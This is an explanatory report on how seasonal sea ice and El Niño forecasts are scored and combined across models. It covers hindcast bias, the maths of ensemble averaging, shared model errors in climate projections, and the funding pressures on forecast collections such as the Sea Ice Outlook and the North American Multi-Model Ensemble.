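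It also changed which models looked best. Two of the most skilful models under the unfair method were among the least skilful under the fair one, so applying the same flawed correction to every model can still rank them unfairly.

Researchers often try to prevent this by cross-validation, leaving out the year being forecast when they estimate the model's error. Risbey and colleagues left out as many as seven years around each forecast, but it made almost no difference because the remaining test years could still be used to estimate how warm the model currently ran. With fair corrections, the dynamical models were generally no better than a simple regression on the current sea surface temperature. Much of the estimated value of seasonal forecasts to Australian farmers comes from hindcasts with unfair corrections, so farmers may benefit less from the real forecasts than estimated.

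Some of the sea ice hindcasts may have the same flaw, as Bushuk and colleagues acknowledge.

### More complicated models did no better

The sea ice comparison also suggests that extra complexity can make forecasts worse. All the statistical models used past sea ice as a predictor, and some added ocean or atmospheric data. On average, models with ocean data did worse from every starting date, and those with atmospheric data did worse from July and September. This is surprising, because the ocean and atmosphere affect the ice, but the models probably overfit. With at most about 43 years of observations, a model with many predictors can easily fit patterns that arose by chance.

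The evidence for this is weak because a few poor models lowered the averages. The two best statistical models were a regression from Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute, which used many ocean and atmospheric predictors, and a neural network from the Korea Polar Research Institute, which used only ice concentration.

Machine learning gave no clear advantage. Seven groups described their methods as machine learning. On average, their forecasts from August and September were about as skillful as those of the other statistical models, and their forecasts from June and July were slightly but not significantly less skillful. The best dynamical model, ECMWF's, used relatively simple ice physics.

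The two leading statistical models were about as accurate as simulations suggest any forecast of total ice extent could be. The models may capture nearly everything that is predictable, or their developers' knowledge of past summers may have helped. Live forecasts, unlike more hindcasts of the same years, could distinguish between these explanations.

### Do forecasts fail in extreme years?

In 2024, Bushuk and colleagues reported that the models' errors were largest in 1996, 2007 and 2012, but that the models also beat the trend line and damped persistence by the most in those years. This interpretation differed from that of earlier studies of the Outlook, which concluded that forecasts do badly when the ice departs sharply from its trend, and from the 2022 abstract, which described the models as struggling in those three years.

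Suppose the trend line gives 4.6 million square kilometres, a model forecasts 4.2 million, and the outcome is 3.6 million. The model has a large error of 0.6 million, but the trend line has a larger one of 1.0 million. In an ordinary year with an outcome of 4.5 million, even a perfect forecast would improve on the trend line by only 0.1 million.

This is a good reason to judge forecasts against a baseline in extreme years as well as ordinary ones. But the result is partly arithmetic, because a forecast can only improve much on a baseline that was far off. The developers of these models also already knew that 2007 and 2012 had been record lows. Even so, the average error for 2012 was hardly lower for forecasts started in August than for those started in July, probably because the models did not predict the storm that peaked on 6 August.

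### The live record for El Niño

El Niño forecasters have a longer live record, with new forecasts every month. In *Skill of Real-Time Seasonal ENSO Model Predictions During 2002-11*, Barnston, Tippett and colleagues (2012) scored the live forecasts of 20 models. These were somewhat less skilful than the forecasts of simpler models in the 1980s and 1990s, but 2002–2011 was also harder to forecast. According to the slides, this was because variability was low, especially in 2004–2007, so there were few large swings to predict. Hindcasts for 1981–2011 suggested that the models had not become worse, and after adjusting for the harder period, the researchers found that skill had risen slightly.

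So the choice of years mattered for El Niño, although it could not explain the gap for sea ice. A short record also gives an imprecise estimate of a model's skill. By the calculation in the slides, a model with a true correlation of 0.6 could show anything from −0.11 to 0.90 in nine cases.

The 2017 study by Barnston and colleagues compared hindcasts from the North American Multi-Model Ensemble with live forecasts from IRI's collection over the same years. The table gives their correlations with the outcomes for 2002–2011.

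| Lead time (months) | Combined forecast, hindcast | Combined forecast, live | Average single model, hindcast | Average single model, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 3.5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 5.5 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 7.5 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The hindcasts did better than the real-time forecasts at every lead time, and the gap widened at longer ones. But the two sets also contained different models, so the table cannot show how much of the gap comes from hindsight. The researchers thought hindsight gave the hindcasts only a slight advantage.

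*Real-time ENSO forecast skill evaluated over the last two decades* (Ehsan, L'Heureux and colleagues, 2024) later analysed the live forecast record up to February 2023. According to *How good have models been at predicting ENSO in the 21st century?*, dynamical models correctly forecast the start of El Niño more than about 60% of the time up to three months ahead. For La Niña, they were right 40–60% of the time up to two seasons ahead, but at longer leads their accuracy fell to 20% and eventually to zero.

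This difference may come from how the models were corrected rather than from greater skill at predicting El Niño. Risbey and colleagues found that models corrected with 1982–1998 data tended to drift too warm in later years, which helps forecasts of warming and hurts forecasts of cooling. When they corrected the models with the later data and tested them on the earlier years, the models drifted too cold, and their advantage over simple regression moved from El Niño onsets to La Niña onsets.

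As a working rule, hindcasts can show which methods are worth trying, but only forecasts recorded in advance can settle whether a method has skill. *Evaluation of the Real-time El Niño Forecasts by the Climate Network Approach* (2024) reports live results from 2011 to 2022 for a method that forecasts El Niño about a year ahead. The method correctly predicted the starts of both El Niño periods that began between 2014 and 2018, gave one false alarm in 2019, and correctly forecast another El Niño in June 2022. These forecasts were made without hindsight, but there were so few events that much of the method's success could still be luck.

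## Why does averaging several models help, and when does it stop helping?

Averaging helps because models make different mistakes, which partly cancel. It stops helping once most of the remaining error is shared by all the models, which for climate models seems to happen after 10 or 15. The average is usually better than a typical model, as the Sea Ice Outlook's median was, but it often only equals the best one. Agreement among models is weak evidence if they share code or data.

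### The error of an average

Suppose $N$ models forecast the same quantity, and each model's error has two parts. The first is a constant bias $b$ that all the models share. The second varies from forecast to forecast, with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and has correlation $r$ between any two models.

The error of the average forecast is then $b$ plus the average of the $N$ changing parts, and its expected square is $b^2$ plus the variance of that average. The sum of the changing parts has $N$ variance terms, each equal to $s^2$, and $N(N-1)$ covariance terms, each equal to $rs^2$. Dividing by $N^2$ turns the variance of the sum into the variance of the average:

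$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \frac{Ns^2 + N(N-1)rs^2}{N^2} = b^2 + s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right]$$

Only the term $(1-r)/N$ shrinks as you add models. The table gives the expected squared error, assuming no shared bias and an error variance of 1 for each model.

| Number of models | Uncorrelated errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
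| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second model removes a quarter of the squared error, and the next eight together remove only another fifth. Adding more models can't bring the squared error below 0.5. A shared bias of 0.5 would add 0.25 to every number in the table.

The effective number of models is the number of independent models whose average would be equally accurate:

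$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

Ten models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent models, and even a thousand would be equivalent to slightly less than two.

Models can share an error because none of them could have predicted an event. No June forecast of Arctic sea ice for 2012 could have included the August storm that broke up the ice, so all of them had that part of the error in common. A high correlation between the models' errors may therefore mean that they have the same flaw, or only that they are all close to the limit of what is predictable, and the formula can't distinguish between the two.

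### Better than most members, but not always the best

The squared error of an average of several forecasts is never larger than the forecasts' mean squared error. It equals that mean minus the forecasts' mean squared distance from their average. For example, suppose two forecasts of sea ice extent are 4.2 and 4.8 million square kilometres and the outcome is 4.6 million. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.10. Each forecast is 0.3 from their average of 4.5, so the average has a squared error of 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01.

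The average can still be less accurate than the best individual forecast. If the forecasts had been 4.5 and 5.3 million, the average would have missed by 0.3 million and the better forecast by 0.1 million.

Seasonal forecasters have tested whether combining models helps for over twenty years. In *A Decade of the North American Multimodel Ensemble (NMME)*, Becker, Kirtman and colleagues (2022) credit three international projects, including DEMETER in 2004, with showing that several models together forecast better than one. They attribute the improvement to errors cancelling out, a clearer common signal and better estimates of uncertainty, citing Hagedorn and colleagues (2005) among others.

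Barnston and colleagues compared the North American ensemble's combined El Niño forecast with those of its eight models over 1982–2015, mostly using hindcasts. The two best models were Canada's CanCM4 and the US weather service's CFSv2. The table gives the forecasts' correlations with observed tropical Pacific temperatures.

| Lead time (months) | Combined forecast | CanCM4 | CFSv2 | Average single model |
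|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 8.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 11.5 | 0.58 | 0.68 | – | 0.52 |

The combined forecast was always better than the average model and roughly as good as the two best, but at the longest lead time it was clearly worse than CanCM4. CFSv2 and another model don't forecast that far ahead, which left six models in the combination. Three of those were versions of one US laboratory's model, and their long-range forecasts were worse than predicting the long-term average.

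An average that only matches the best model is still useful, because forecasters have to choose a model before they know which will do best. Barnston and colleagues used three decades of results to identify the two best models. Each of the eight models had the largest errors in the set during some periods and the smallest during others.

The evidence from Antarctica is all from live forecasts. Massonnet, Barreira and colleagues (2023), in *SIPN South*, scored six summers of forecasts from a project modelled on the Arctic Outlook. Their score extends the Brier score to quantities such as ice area, and penalises forecasts that are centred on the wrong value or too spread out. The table gives scores for February ice area, where lower is better. The climatological baseline is the spread of values from the previous 30 years, and the last column is for an ocean and sea ice model from UCLouvain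 in Belgium.

| Summer | Climatological baseline | Statistical models combined | Dynamical models combined | All combined | UCLouvain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 2018–19 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 2019–20 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 2020–21 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 2021–22 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 2022–23 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
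| **Average** | **0.36** | **0.34** | **0.21** | **0.20** | **0.15** |

The combined forecast beat the baseline every summer, and it beat most contributors. But UCLouvain's model beat the combined forecast in five of six summers. This might be luck, since there were many contributors and few summers. The model also starts the melt season with too much ice and then melts it too fast, so these two errors may have cancelled out by February.

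The statistical models were much worse on average than the dynamical models, yet adding them did not make the forecasts worse overall. In three summers the combination beat either kind alone, presumably because their errors differed. In the last two summers, when the ice reached record lows, the dynamical models did better alone.

The climatological baseline was also easy to beat while Antarctic sea ice was unusually low. In February 2026, when the ice was close to its long-term average again, the combined forecast and the baseline were both among the five best of 15 entries, SIPN South reported.

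### Overconfident models

Averaging also helps when models forecast departures from normal that are too large. Barnston and colleagues found that nearly all the individual El Niño models did this, especially in forecasts made before the northern spring, when El Niño is hardest to predict. The combined forecast had almost none of this error.

Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the outcome has a variance of 1 and half of that variance is predictable. Each model captures the predictable half perfectly but adds its own random noise with a variance of 0.5. A single model's forecasts then vary as much as the outcome does, but their correlation with it is only 0.5. The model therefore has a mean squared error of 1 and a skill score of zero.

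Any two of these models have errors with a correlation of 0.5, because both miss the same unpredictable half. They therefore correspond to the middle column of the first table. The average of ten has a mean squared error of 0.55 and a skill score of 0.45. Its forecasts also have a lower variance, 0.55, because averaging cancels most of the noise but keeps the predictable part. Halving a single model's departures from normal would raise its score only to 0.25.

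Pooling can also improve probability forecasts. If each model gives a narrow range and the ranges are in different places, the pooled range is wider and more likely to include the outcome. In Antarctica, the range containing the middle 80% of the forecasts included the outcome in all six summers. In 2022–23, several contributors' own ranges were too narrow and missed the outcome. But this benefit depends on the models being overconfident. If each model's range were already the right width, the pooled range would tend to be too wide.

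### More runs or more models?

Forecasting centres run each model several times from slightly different starting conditions, and the North American ensemble has about 100 runs in total. So its advantage over a single model could come from having more runs rather than different models.

Averaging many runs of one model reduces only the random variation between runs, while averaging several models also reduces the errors specific to each model. Suppose a single run has an error variance of 1, of which 0.3 is common to all models, 0.3 is specific to the model, and 0.4 is random variation between runs. Running one model 100 times removes nearly all the random variation but leaves the rest, for an error variance of about 0.60. Running ten models once each gives a much lower error variance of 0.3 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.37 with a tenth of the runs, provided the models really are different.

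A 2012 change to the North American ensemble is consistent with this. The ensemble lost three older models and gained two Canadian ones, which reduced the number of runs in its hindcasts from about 90 to about 70. Becker and colleagues report that its hindcasts of surface temperature nevertheless became substantially more skilful. But the new models may simply have been better, so this isn't a clean test of diversity. Barnston and colleagues cite a 2014 study by DelSole and colleagues for the idea that different models can each capture part of the predictable signal, but did not measure how much this helped in forecasting El Niño.

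### Mean, median or weights?

The Outlook uses the median, which makes sense when anyone can enter, because one bad forecast hardly moves it. Suppose that four groups forecast 4.3, 4.4, 4.5 and 4.6 million square kilometres and a fifth forecasts 3.1 million, as the Met Office's model did in June 2024. The fifth forecast lowers the mean from 4.45 million to 4.18 million, but lowers the median only to 4.4 million. However, the median makes less use of the other forecasts. If errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a median needs about 57% more forecasts than a mean to be equally accurate.

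It seems obvious that better models should also count for more. With two models whose errors have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $r$, the weight on the first model that minimises the expected squared error is

$$w_1 = \frac{s_2^2 - r s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 r s_1 s_2}$$

and the second model gets the rest. If the second model's typical error is twice as large as the first's and the correlation is 0.5, the first model should get all the weight. At a correlation of 0.75 it should get 125% and the second model −25%. A negative weight can make sense, because the worse model is then mainly a guide to the error that the two have in common. But it would be a risky thing to rely on unless one knew the correlation very well.

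Forecasters must estimate the models' error variances and correlations from short records. Eight models have eight variances and 28 pairwise correlations, and a seasonal forecaster may have only about 30 years of results for each time of year. If the true correlation between two models' errors is 0.5, an estimate from 30 cases could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7.

Unequal weights can improve the average only slightly when the models are similarly good. Suppose two models have typical errors of 1 and 1.2, with a correlation of 0.5. Equal weights give an expected squared error of 0.91, and the best possible weights give 0.87. If the worse model happened to look better in a short record and received 80% of the weight, the expected squared error would be 1.15, worse than the 1 from using the better model alone.

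Tests on real forecasts have had similar results. NOAA's *Climate Test Bed e-Newsletter* (2016) describes Huug van den Dool's attempt to weight the North American ensemble's models when forecasting the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that affects winter weather in Europe and eastern North America. He had trouble calculating reliable weights or improving on equal ones. Removing models with negative calculated weights looked more promising.

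"Equal weights" can mean two things. The US Climate Prediction Center gives each model the same weight, whereas Barnston and colleagues gave each run the same weight. CFSv2 had 24 of the 96 runs, so it made up a quarter of their average, but would have made up an eighth under the Center's method. Barnston and colleagues reasoned that a model with more runs provides more independent information. That is right if most of the error is random variation between runs, but less so if most of it comes from the model itself.

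### Two El Niño models that went wrong together

In 2016 forecasters traced an error in two of the North American ensemble's models to data that both had used. A strong El Niño was ending, and in early March most of the models predicted that the tropical Pacific would keep cooling quickly and reach normal or La Niña conditions by summer. The two models with the error, CFSv2 and CCSM4, predicted only slight cooling, followed by more El Niño.

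El Niño rarely occurs two years in a row, so forecasters were suspicious. They noticed that these two models, unlike the others, took their starting conditions from the same reanalysis, a reconstruction of the ocean and atmosphere that blends observations with a model. Becker and colleagues report that the forecasters found large patches of falsely cold water in the reanalysis, below the surface of the tropical Atlantic. Once the US weather service corrected it, the forecast for the Pacific became realistic again. The faulty data had also hurt CFSv2's forecasts during the 2015–16 El Niño, and NOAA described the multi-model forecasts as a backstop.

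The past errors of CFSv2 and CCSM4 already suggested that the two models were not independent. Barnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the models' errors in forecasts of the current month. Part of that correlation came from a change in the reanalysis around 1999, after which CFSv2's forecasts went from too cool to too warm. With that shift removed, the correlation was still 0.77, compared with 0.34 between CFSv2 and NASA's model. The formula for the effective number gives about 1.1 independent models for CFSv2 and CCSM4 together, and about 1.5 for CFSv2 and NASA's model.

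It helped that only two of the seven models used the faulty reanalysis. If four had used it, the median would have been wrong and the three correct models would have looked like the outliers. If all seven had, there would have been no disagreement to investigate. Forecasts of AI progress that all start from one dataset could have the same problem.

The North American models share at least one error. *Prediction Challenges From Errors in Tropical Pacific Sea Surface Temperature Trends* (2022) reports that they predicted more warming in the central and eastern equatorial Pacific than occurred between 1982 and 2020. Becker and colleagues found that this error grows with lead time, and that forecasts of El Niño several months ahead became less skilful over the ensemble's first decade, even though its forecasts of ocean temperature in general improved. Averaging the models can't remove a shared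 error, and comparing them with each other would not reveal it. Researchers found this one by comparing the forecasts with observations.

### How many climate models are there?

Shared errors are harder to detect in long-range climate projections because nobody can check the projections for decades. Researchers have traditionally given every model equal weight in these projections, an approach Gavin (2018) calls "model democracy" in *Model Independence Day*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate. In tests of how well models simulate the present climate, the average of all the models generally does better than any single one. This differs from the El Niño result, probably because the tests cover many quantities and no model is best at all of them. But the average stops improving after 10 or 15 models, which would not happen if the models were unbiased and independent.

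Many of the models share code. *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble* (Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell, 2015) found that over a quarter of the models it examined from CMIP's fifth phase used some version of the same US atmosphere model. One Chinese model had the same atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land code as an American one, with ocean waves added. Copying components that work is sensible, since writing new ones takes enormous effort, but the copies pull the average towards their shared result. If three models project warming of 2, 3 and 4°C, the average is 3°C. If two more centres submit near-copies of the hottest model, the average rises to about 3.4°C without any new evidence.

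Counting one model per institution would not solve this, because some institutions submit models that differ from each other, such as two with different ocean components, and some models from different institutions share code. Tracing every model's code would be a huge task, partly because many centres don't publish theirs. Sanderson and colleagues instead measured how similar the models' simulated climates were, and gave less weight to models that closely resembled others, as well as to inaccurate ones.

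Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, tried to work out how many independent models there were among 24 from CMIP's third phase. They compared each model's simulation of the late twentieth century with observations for 35 quantities, such as rainfall and air temperature, and mapped the errors. They then removed from each map the part that matched the average error of all the models, and calculated how strongly the remaining maps were correlated. One of their two methods used the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the table of correlations, which measure how much of the variation belongs to each separate pattern:

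$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum \lambda_i^2}$$

If all the maps are identical, only one eigenvalue is above zero and the result is 1. If the maps are uncorrelated, all the eigenvalues are equal and the result is 24.

One method found the 24 models equivalent to about 7.5 independent models, and the other found them equivalent to about 9. A 25th model would have added an estimated 1–1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if it were independent. The most similar pairs came from the same centre or shared code, but models outside these pairs also had a lot in common.

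When Pennell and Reichler left the common error in, the first method gave only three or four effective models. This lower figure is more relevant to the accuracy of an average, because averaging does not remove the common error. Their measure still gives higher values than the effective number defined earlier. For 24 models whose errors all have a correlation of 0.5, their formula gives 3.6 and the earlier one gives 1.9, so an effective number is hard to interpret without its definition.

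Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, doubt that there is a sound basis for saying how many independent estimates a set of climate models amounts to. Their example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, for which the models in CMIP's third phase gave values from 2.1 to 4.4°C. If these amounted to eight independent estimates, each equally likely to be too high or too low, all eight would be on the same side of the truth only once in 128 times. We could then be more than 99% sure that the true value was within the models' range. Annan and Hargreaves find this hard to believe, given the limitations that all climate models share.

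They prefer to start from the definition of independence in probability theory. Two models $A$ and $B$ are independent, given the true value $S$, if

$$P(A \mid B, S) = P(A \mid S)$$

If models $A$ and $B$ are independent, someone who knew the truth could not predict $A$'s result any better after seeing $B$'s. Climate models fail this test because their errors are similar. If one model has too much rain in some region, another probably does too. On this view, independence also depends on what the researcher knows. Two models may seem independent until a researcher learns that they share an ocean component.

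However, similarity between models isn't always a fault. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, point out that all models should resemble the real climate, so two accurate models will resemble each other. A scheme that gives less weight to similar models could therefore give too little weight to accurate ones. Ideally, models would agree on processes that are well established by observations and differ on those that are still uncertain, but the two are hard to tell apart in a model's output.

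Abramowitz and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which averages of models chosen only for their accuracy could be worse than averages of models chosen at random, because the selection ignored how closely the models were related. They recommend testing any weighting scheme on data not used to design it. Gavin adds that researchers often select models by a measure of skill without checking whether it is related to what they want to predict. When it isn't, the selected models usually give much the same projection as the full set.

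### Climate models that warmed too fast

The sixth phase of CMIP made equal weighting much harder to defend. Its models had climate sensitivities from about 1.8 to 5.6°C. The IPCC's 2021 assessment, which also considered observed warming, evidence from past climates and the physics of individual processes, put the most likely value at 3°C and the very likely range at 2 to 5°C. Several models were above that range, mainly because of how their clouds responded to warming, and a number of the most sensitive models also simulated more warming in recent decades than occurred. Some were closely related, such as HadGEM3 and UKESM1, two British models with sensitivities above 5°C that use the same atmosphere model.

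A simple average would have included these models at full weight and projected too much warming. The IPCC therefore combined the models' results with observed warming and its own estimate of climate sensitivity, for the first time in its main projections of global temperature. This was easier to justify than most weighting schemes, because there is a physical reason to expect a model that has already warmed too fast to keep doing so. The 2013 assessment had made an exception for Arctic sea ice with a similar justification. As Gavin notes, how quickly a model loses ice depends on how much it starts with, so researchers could select models that started with a realistic amount.

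For many other quantities, such as regional rainfall, the IPCC presented what the models projected at a given level of warming, for example 2°C. A model that reached 2°C too early could then still help show what a world that warm would be like. The IPCC also kept the most sensitive models as a guide to unlikely but severe outcomes, because the evidence had not ruled those outcomes out.

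## What has kept climate forecast collections running, and what has ended them?

The steadiest climate forecast collections supply agencies that need forecasts on a fixed schedule, while those that relied on research grants have had more trouble. The Sea Ice Outlook's last grant phase ended in 2023, and its host organisation closed in 2025. The Outlook still collects forecasts, but from fewer groups and with donated labour. The North American Multi-Model Ensemble has replaced nearly all its original models since 2011 and still produces forecasts every month. But there are only a handful of such collections, and changes in US federal funding hit several at about the same time, so it is hard to say which of their differences mattered.

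### How the Outlook lost its grants and its host

In 2014 a research group called the Sea Ice Prediction Network took over the Outlook, with a first grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). According to NSIDC's *Sea Ice Prediction Network (SIPN)*, the network had two funded phases, from 2014 to 2017 and from 2018 to 2023. Later funding also came from NOAA, the US Office of Naval Research, the US Department of Energy, Britain's Natural Environment Research Council and an international programme called the Year of Polar Prediction. No grant followed the second phase, and in 2024 the network's lead scientists ran the Outlook without dedicated funding, while ARCUS paid for its part of the work from its own budget.

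ARCUS was a nonprofit founded in 1988 to connect Arctic researchers. It ran the Outlook's website and helped edit the reports. In fiscal year 2023 it received $1.7 million from NSF, 93% of its funding, according to Inside Climate News' *After Trump Cut the National Science Foundation by 56 Percent* (2025). ARCUS had been trying to find other funders, but these figures imply that its other funding came to only about $130,000.

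*The End of an Era for Arctic Research* (Rose, 2025) reports that NSF then ended this stream of funding but told ARCUS it would invite proposals for an Arctic community hub, which would have suited ARCUS perfectly. After the 2024 presidential election, the hub programme disappeared. ARCUS cut its paid staff from 13 to eight and then to three, and went fully virtual to save money. Its board considered continuing with only volunteers, but everyone involved already had a full-time job. The board recommended closing, the member organisations reluctantly agreed, and ARCUS closed on 30 September 2025. Audrey Taylor, its executive director, said ARCUS had no time to adapt to the sudden loss of a budget of about $2 million a year.

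The immediate cause of the closure was that NSF ended one funding stream and did not reopen the competition that might have replaced it. An organisation that depends on one programme can lose nearly all its income this way even if the funder's total budget hardly changes. The headline in Inside Climate News suggests that a 56% cut to NSF caused the closure, but that figure was President Trump's budget request. At the time, the House of Representatives was proposing a 23% cut and the Senate only 0.7%.

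### The move and the missing forecasts

The Outlook continued after its host, ARCUS, closed, partly because ARCUS had done only some of the work. For the June 2025 report, a NOAA scientist was the lead author, NSIDC managed the submissions, and researchers at the University of Washington and the University of Alaska Fairbanks contributed. According to ARCUS, the two universities, NSIDC and ARCUS itself supported the 2025 season in kind. The season's last deadline fell one week before ARCUS closed. In its final message, ARCUS directed people to a separate website for the Sea Ice Prediction Network. The network now uses a Google group as its mailing list, and Rose reports that NSIDC will continue to support it.

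The past forecasts were safe because another institution held them. Bhatt and colleagues had archived the submissions from 2008 to 2024 at the Arctic Data Center. ARCUS also deposited its reports in a public repository, and the Internet Archive has copies of its websites. Scoring the Outlook's first 15 years against damped persistence required the old submissions.

The Outlook had already cut back its reports. Bushuk and colleagues limited the summer 2025 reports to total Arctic extent while they looked for funding. They still collected maps and forecasts for Alaska and the Antarctic, but planned to discuss them only in early 2026. The combined map had been the Outlook's strongest result against a baseline, but a forecast map published after the season is useful only for research. According to the Met Office, the organisers also invited forecasts for August but published no August report.

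Contributors had been leaving for some time, as the number of forecasts of total Arctic extent shows.

| Outlook report | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | 34 |
| July 2024 | 22 |
| August 2024 | 24 |
| June 2025 | 27 |
| July 2025 | 22 |
| June 2026 | 18 |

ARCUS reported the 2018 figure, and the Sea Ice Prediction Network reported those for 2024. June rounds give the fairest comparison, since some groups take part in only some months. The June count fell by a fifth in the seven years to 2025 and then by a third the next year. The closure may have caused part of the later fall, because groups had to find a new site and follow a new mailing list. But US research groups were also losing their own funding that year, and a one-year drop could be chance. The July count was the same in 2025 as in 2024.

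Losing nine forecasts probably did little harm to the combined forecast. If the errors of any two groups have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 18 forecasts instead of 27 raises the expected squared error by less than 2%. The loss does more harm to research on methods, because only seven groups submitted dynamical forecasts in July 2025, and comparisons of different kinds of model are very uncertain with so few.

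The June 2026 round took place after the move, and the Met Office quoted its results in early July. The Met Office's August briefing gave no Outlook figures, which might suggest that the July round was late or did not happen. This is weak evidence, because the briefing used data only up to 2 August, and the previous year's July report did not come out until mid-August or later.

### A monthly ensemble whose models come and go

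The North American Multi-Model Ensemble has a short protocol. Each centre delivers its forecasts by a monthly deadline, on a common grid and for a common set of lead times, using the same model version that produced its hindcasts. Centres make most other choices themselves, including how detailed the model is and which data it starts from.

For example, NOAA's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) contributed the SPEAR model, which simulates the atmosphere on a half-degree grid and uses a finer ocean grid in the tropics. IRI's *Models NMME GFDL-SPEAR FORECAST MONTHLY tref*, part of the ensemble's open archive, provides SPEAR's temperatures on a one-degree grid, for 12 monthly lead times and 30 runs, so people can compare SPEAR with another model without knowing much about how either works. A file listing from NOAA (2025) shows that SPEAR's rainfall and temperature forecasts for 8 April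 2025 were in place on the afternoon of 7 April.

The rule about model versions matters because forecasters use the hindcasts to correct the forecasts. Suppose a model runs 0.5°C too warm and its developers fix this without redoing the hindcasts. Forecasters would keep subtracting 0.5°C, making the new forecasts 0.5°C too cold. But the rule also makes upgrades take a lot of computing. With one start a month for 30 years and, say, ten runs from each start, a centre must run 3,600 simulations before its new model can join.

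Even so, centres have replaced their models repeatedly. The table is based on NOAA's *About the North American Multi-Model Ensemble* and, for the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), on *Initialized Seasonal Prediction with the NCAR Models*.

| Centre | Earlier models | Models on 8 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US weather service | – | CFSv2 |
| Environment and Climate Change Canada | CMC1 and CMC2, then CanCM4i and GEM_NEMO | CanESM5, GEM5.2-NEMO |
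| NCAR | CCSM3 | CCSM4, CESM1 |
| NASA | An earlier version of GEOS | GEOS-S2S-2 |
| GFDL | CM2.1 and FLOR, then SPEAR | None |

CFSv2 is the only model left from the ensemble's first year. Rankings of the models therefore go out of date quickly. The Canadian model CanCM4 was one of the two best at forecasting El Niño over 1982–2015, but Canada replaced it with an updated version in 2019 and has since replaced that version too. Forecasters can cope with the changes because each new model comes with its own hindcasts.

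A switch to quarterly forecasts partly explains why SPEAR is missing from the June 2025 list. The IRI archive has a SPEAR forecast for every month from December 2020 to May 2025, and none after that. In July 2025, according to GFDL's *SPEAR*, the laboratory began supplying forecasts only in January, April, July and October, "until further notice", which is too seldom to meet a monthly deadline. GFDL gave no reason for the change and said its research on SPEAR would continue.

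The ensemble carried on with six models. When any one model is missing, forecasters can average the rest and still deliver on time. They have a reason to do so, because the US Climate Prediction Center uses the ensemble when it prepares its official seasonal outlooks. If the ensemble stopped, forecasters with their own deadlines would notice within a month, whereas the Outlook has never had users of this kind.

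But the ensemble lost some of its ability to catch errors. In 2016 forecasters noticed a fault in the data behind CFSv2 and CCSM4 because the other five models gave different forecasts. According to *Initialized Seasonal Prediction with the NCAR Models*, CESM1 starts from the same reconstruction of past conditions as CFSv2 and CCSM4, so three of the six models in the June 2025 list share that source. If the reconstruction went wrong again, the ensemble might split evenly, and forecasters would find it harder to tell which half was wrong.

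Its funding is also less diverse than it looks. NOAA asks data users to acknowledge four supporters, all of them parts of the US government: NOAA itself, NSF, NASA and the Department of Energy. Canada supplies two of the six models, too few to replace the ensemble if the American centres withdrew.

### Collections that run on volunteers

CMIP, the long-running comparison of climate models, is much larger than either of these collections and depends heavily on unpaid work. Modelling centres fund their own simulations, and the scientists who design the experiments mostly volunteer their time. A small international project office, opened in 2022 and hosted by the European Space Agency, coordinates the work. CMIP could continue if it lost several centres, although losing the office would leave volunteers with much more administration. A projection for 2100 is also easier to postpone than a seasonal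 forecast that is due by the 8th of the month.

SIPN South, the Antarctic counterpart of the Outlook, is a closer comparison. It invited forecasts for its ninth summer in late 2025, after collecting more than 4,000 forecasts from 29 contributors on five continents. It runs one round a year, while the Outlook runs up to four. It also offers every contributor co-authorship on future papers, which gives researchers a professional reason to take part. This requires almost nothing from the organisers, but it probably works better for academics than for contributors such as a weather agency that doesn't need publications.

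### Measurements need funding too

A forecast collection also depends on someone continuing to measure the outcome in the same way. The Outlook relies on NSIDC's Sea Ice Index for these measurements. NOAA has ended its support for the index, according to The Daily Climate's *Funding cuts for Arctic sea ice monitoring risk key climate data*. The index continues, but with less maintenance and slower responses to problems.

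On 31 July 2025 the satellite sensor behind the index stopped providing data, and NSIDC switched to a different one. Bushuk and colleagues explained that NSIDC had processed the new data to be consistent with the old and would recalculate all of 2025 from the new sensor, but that the extents would still change. Forecasters who submitted in June had fitted their models to measurements from the old sensor, so even a small difference between the sensors would count as forecast error.

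The two main indices show how large such differences can be. In September 2025 the Met Office's index gave an extent of 5.23 million square kilometres and NSIDC's gave about 4.75 million. The gap of 0.48 million was 0.10 million larger than the Met Office's usual adjustment. The Outlook's June median was 0.40 million too low on NSIDC's index, which contributors were asked to forecast, and 0.50 million too low on the Met Office's index after adjustment. The change of sensor affected both indices and may partly explain the larger gap. The Met Office thought it had probably made the 2025 measurements more uncertain than normal.

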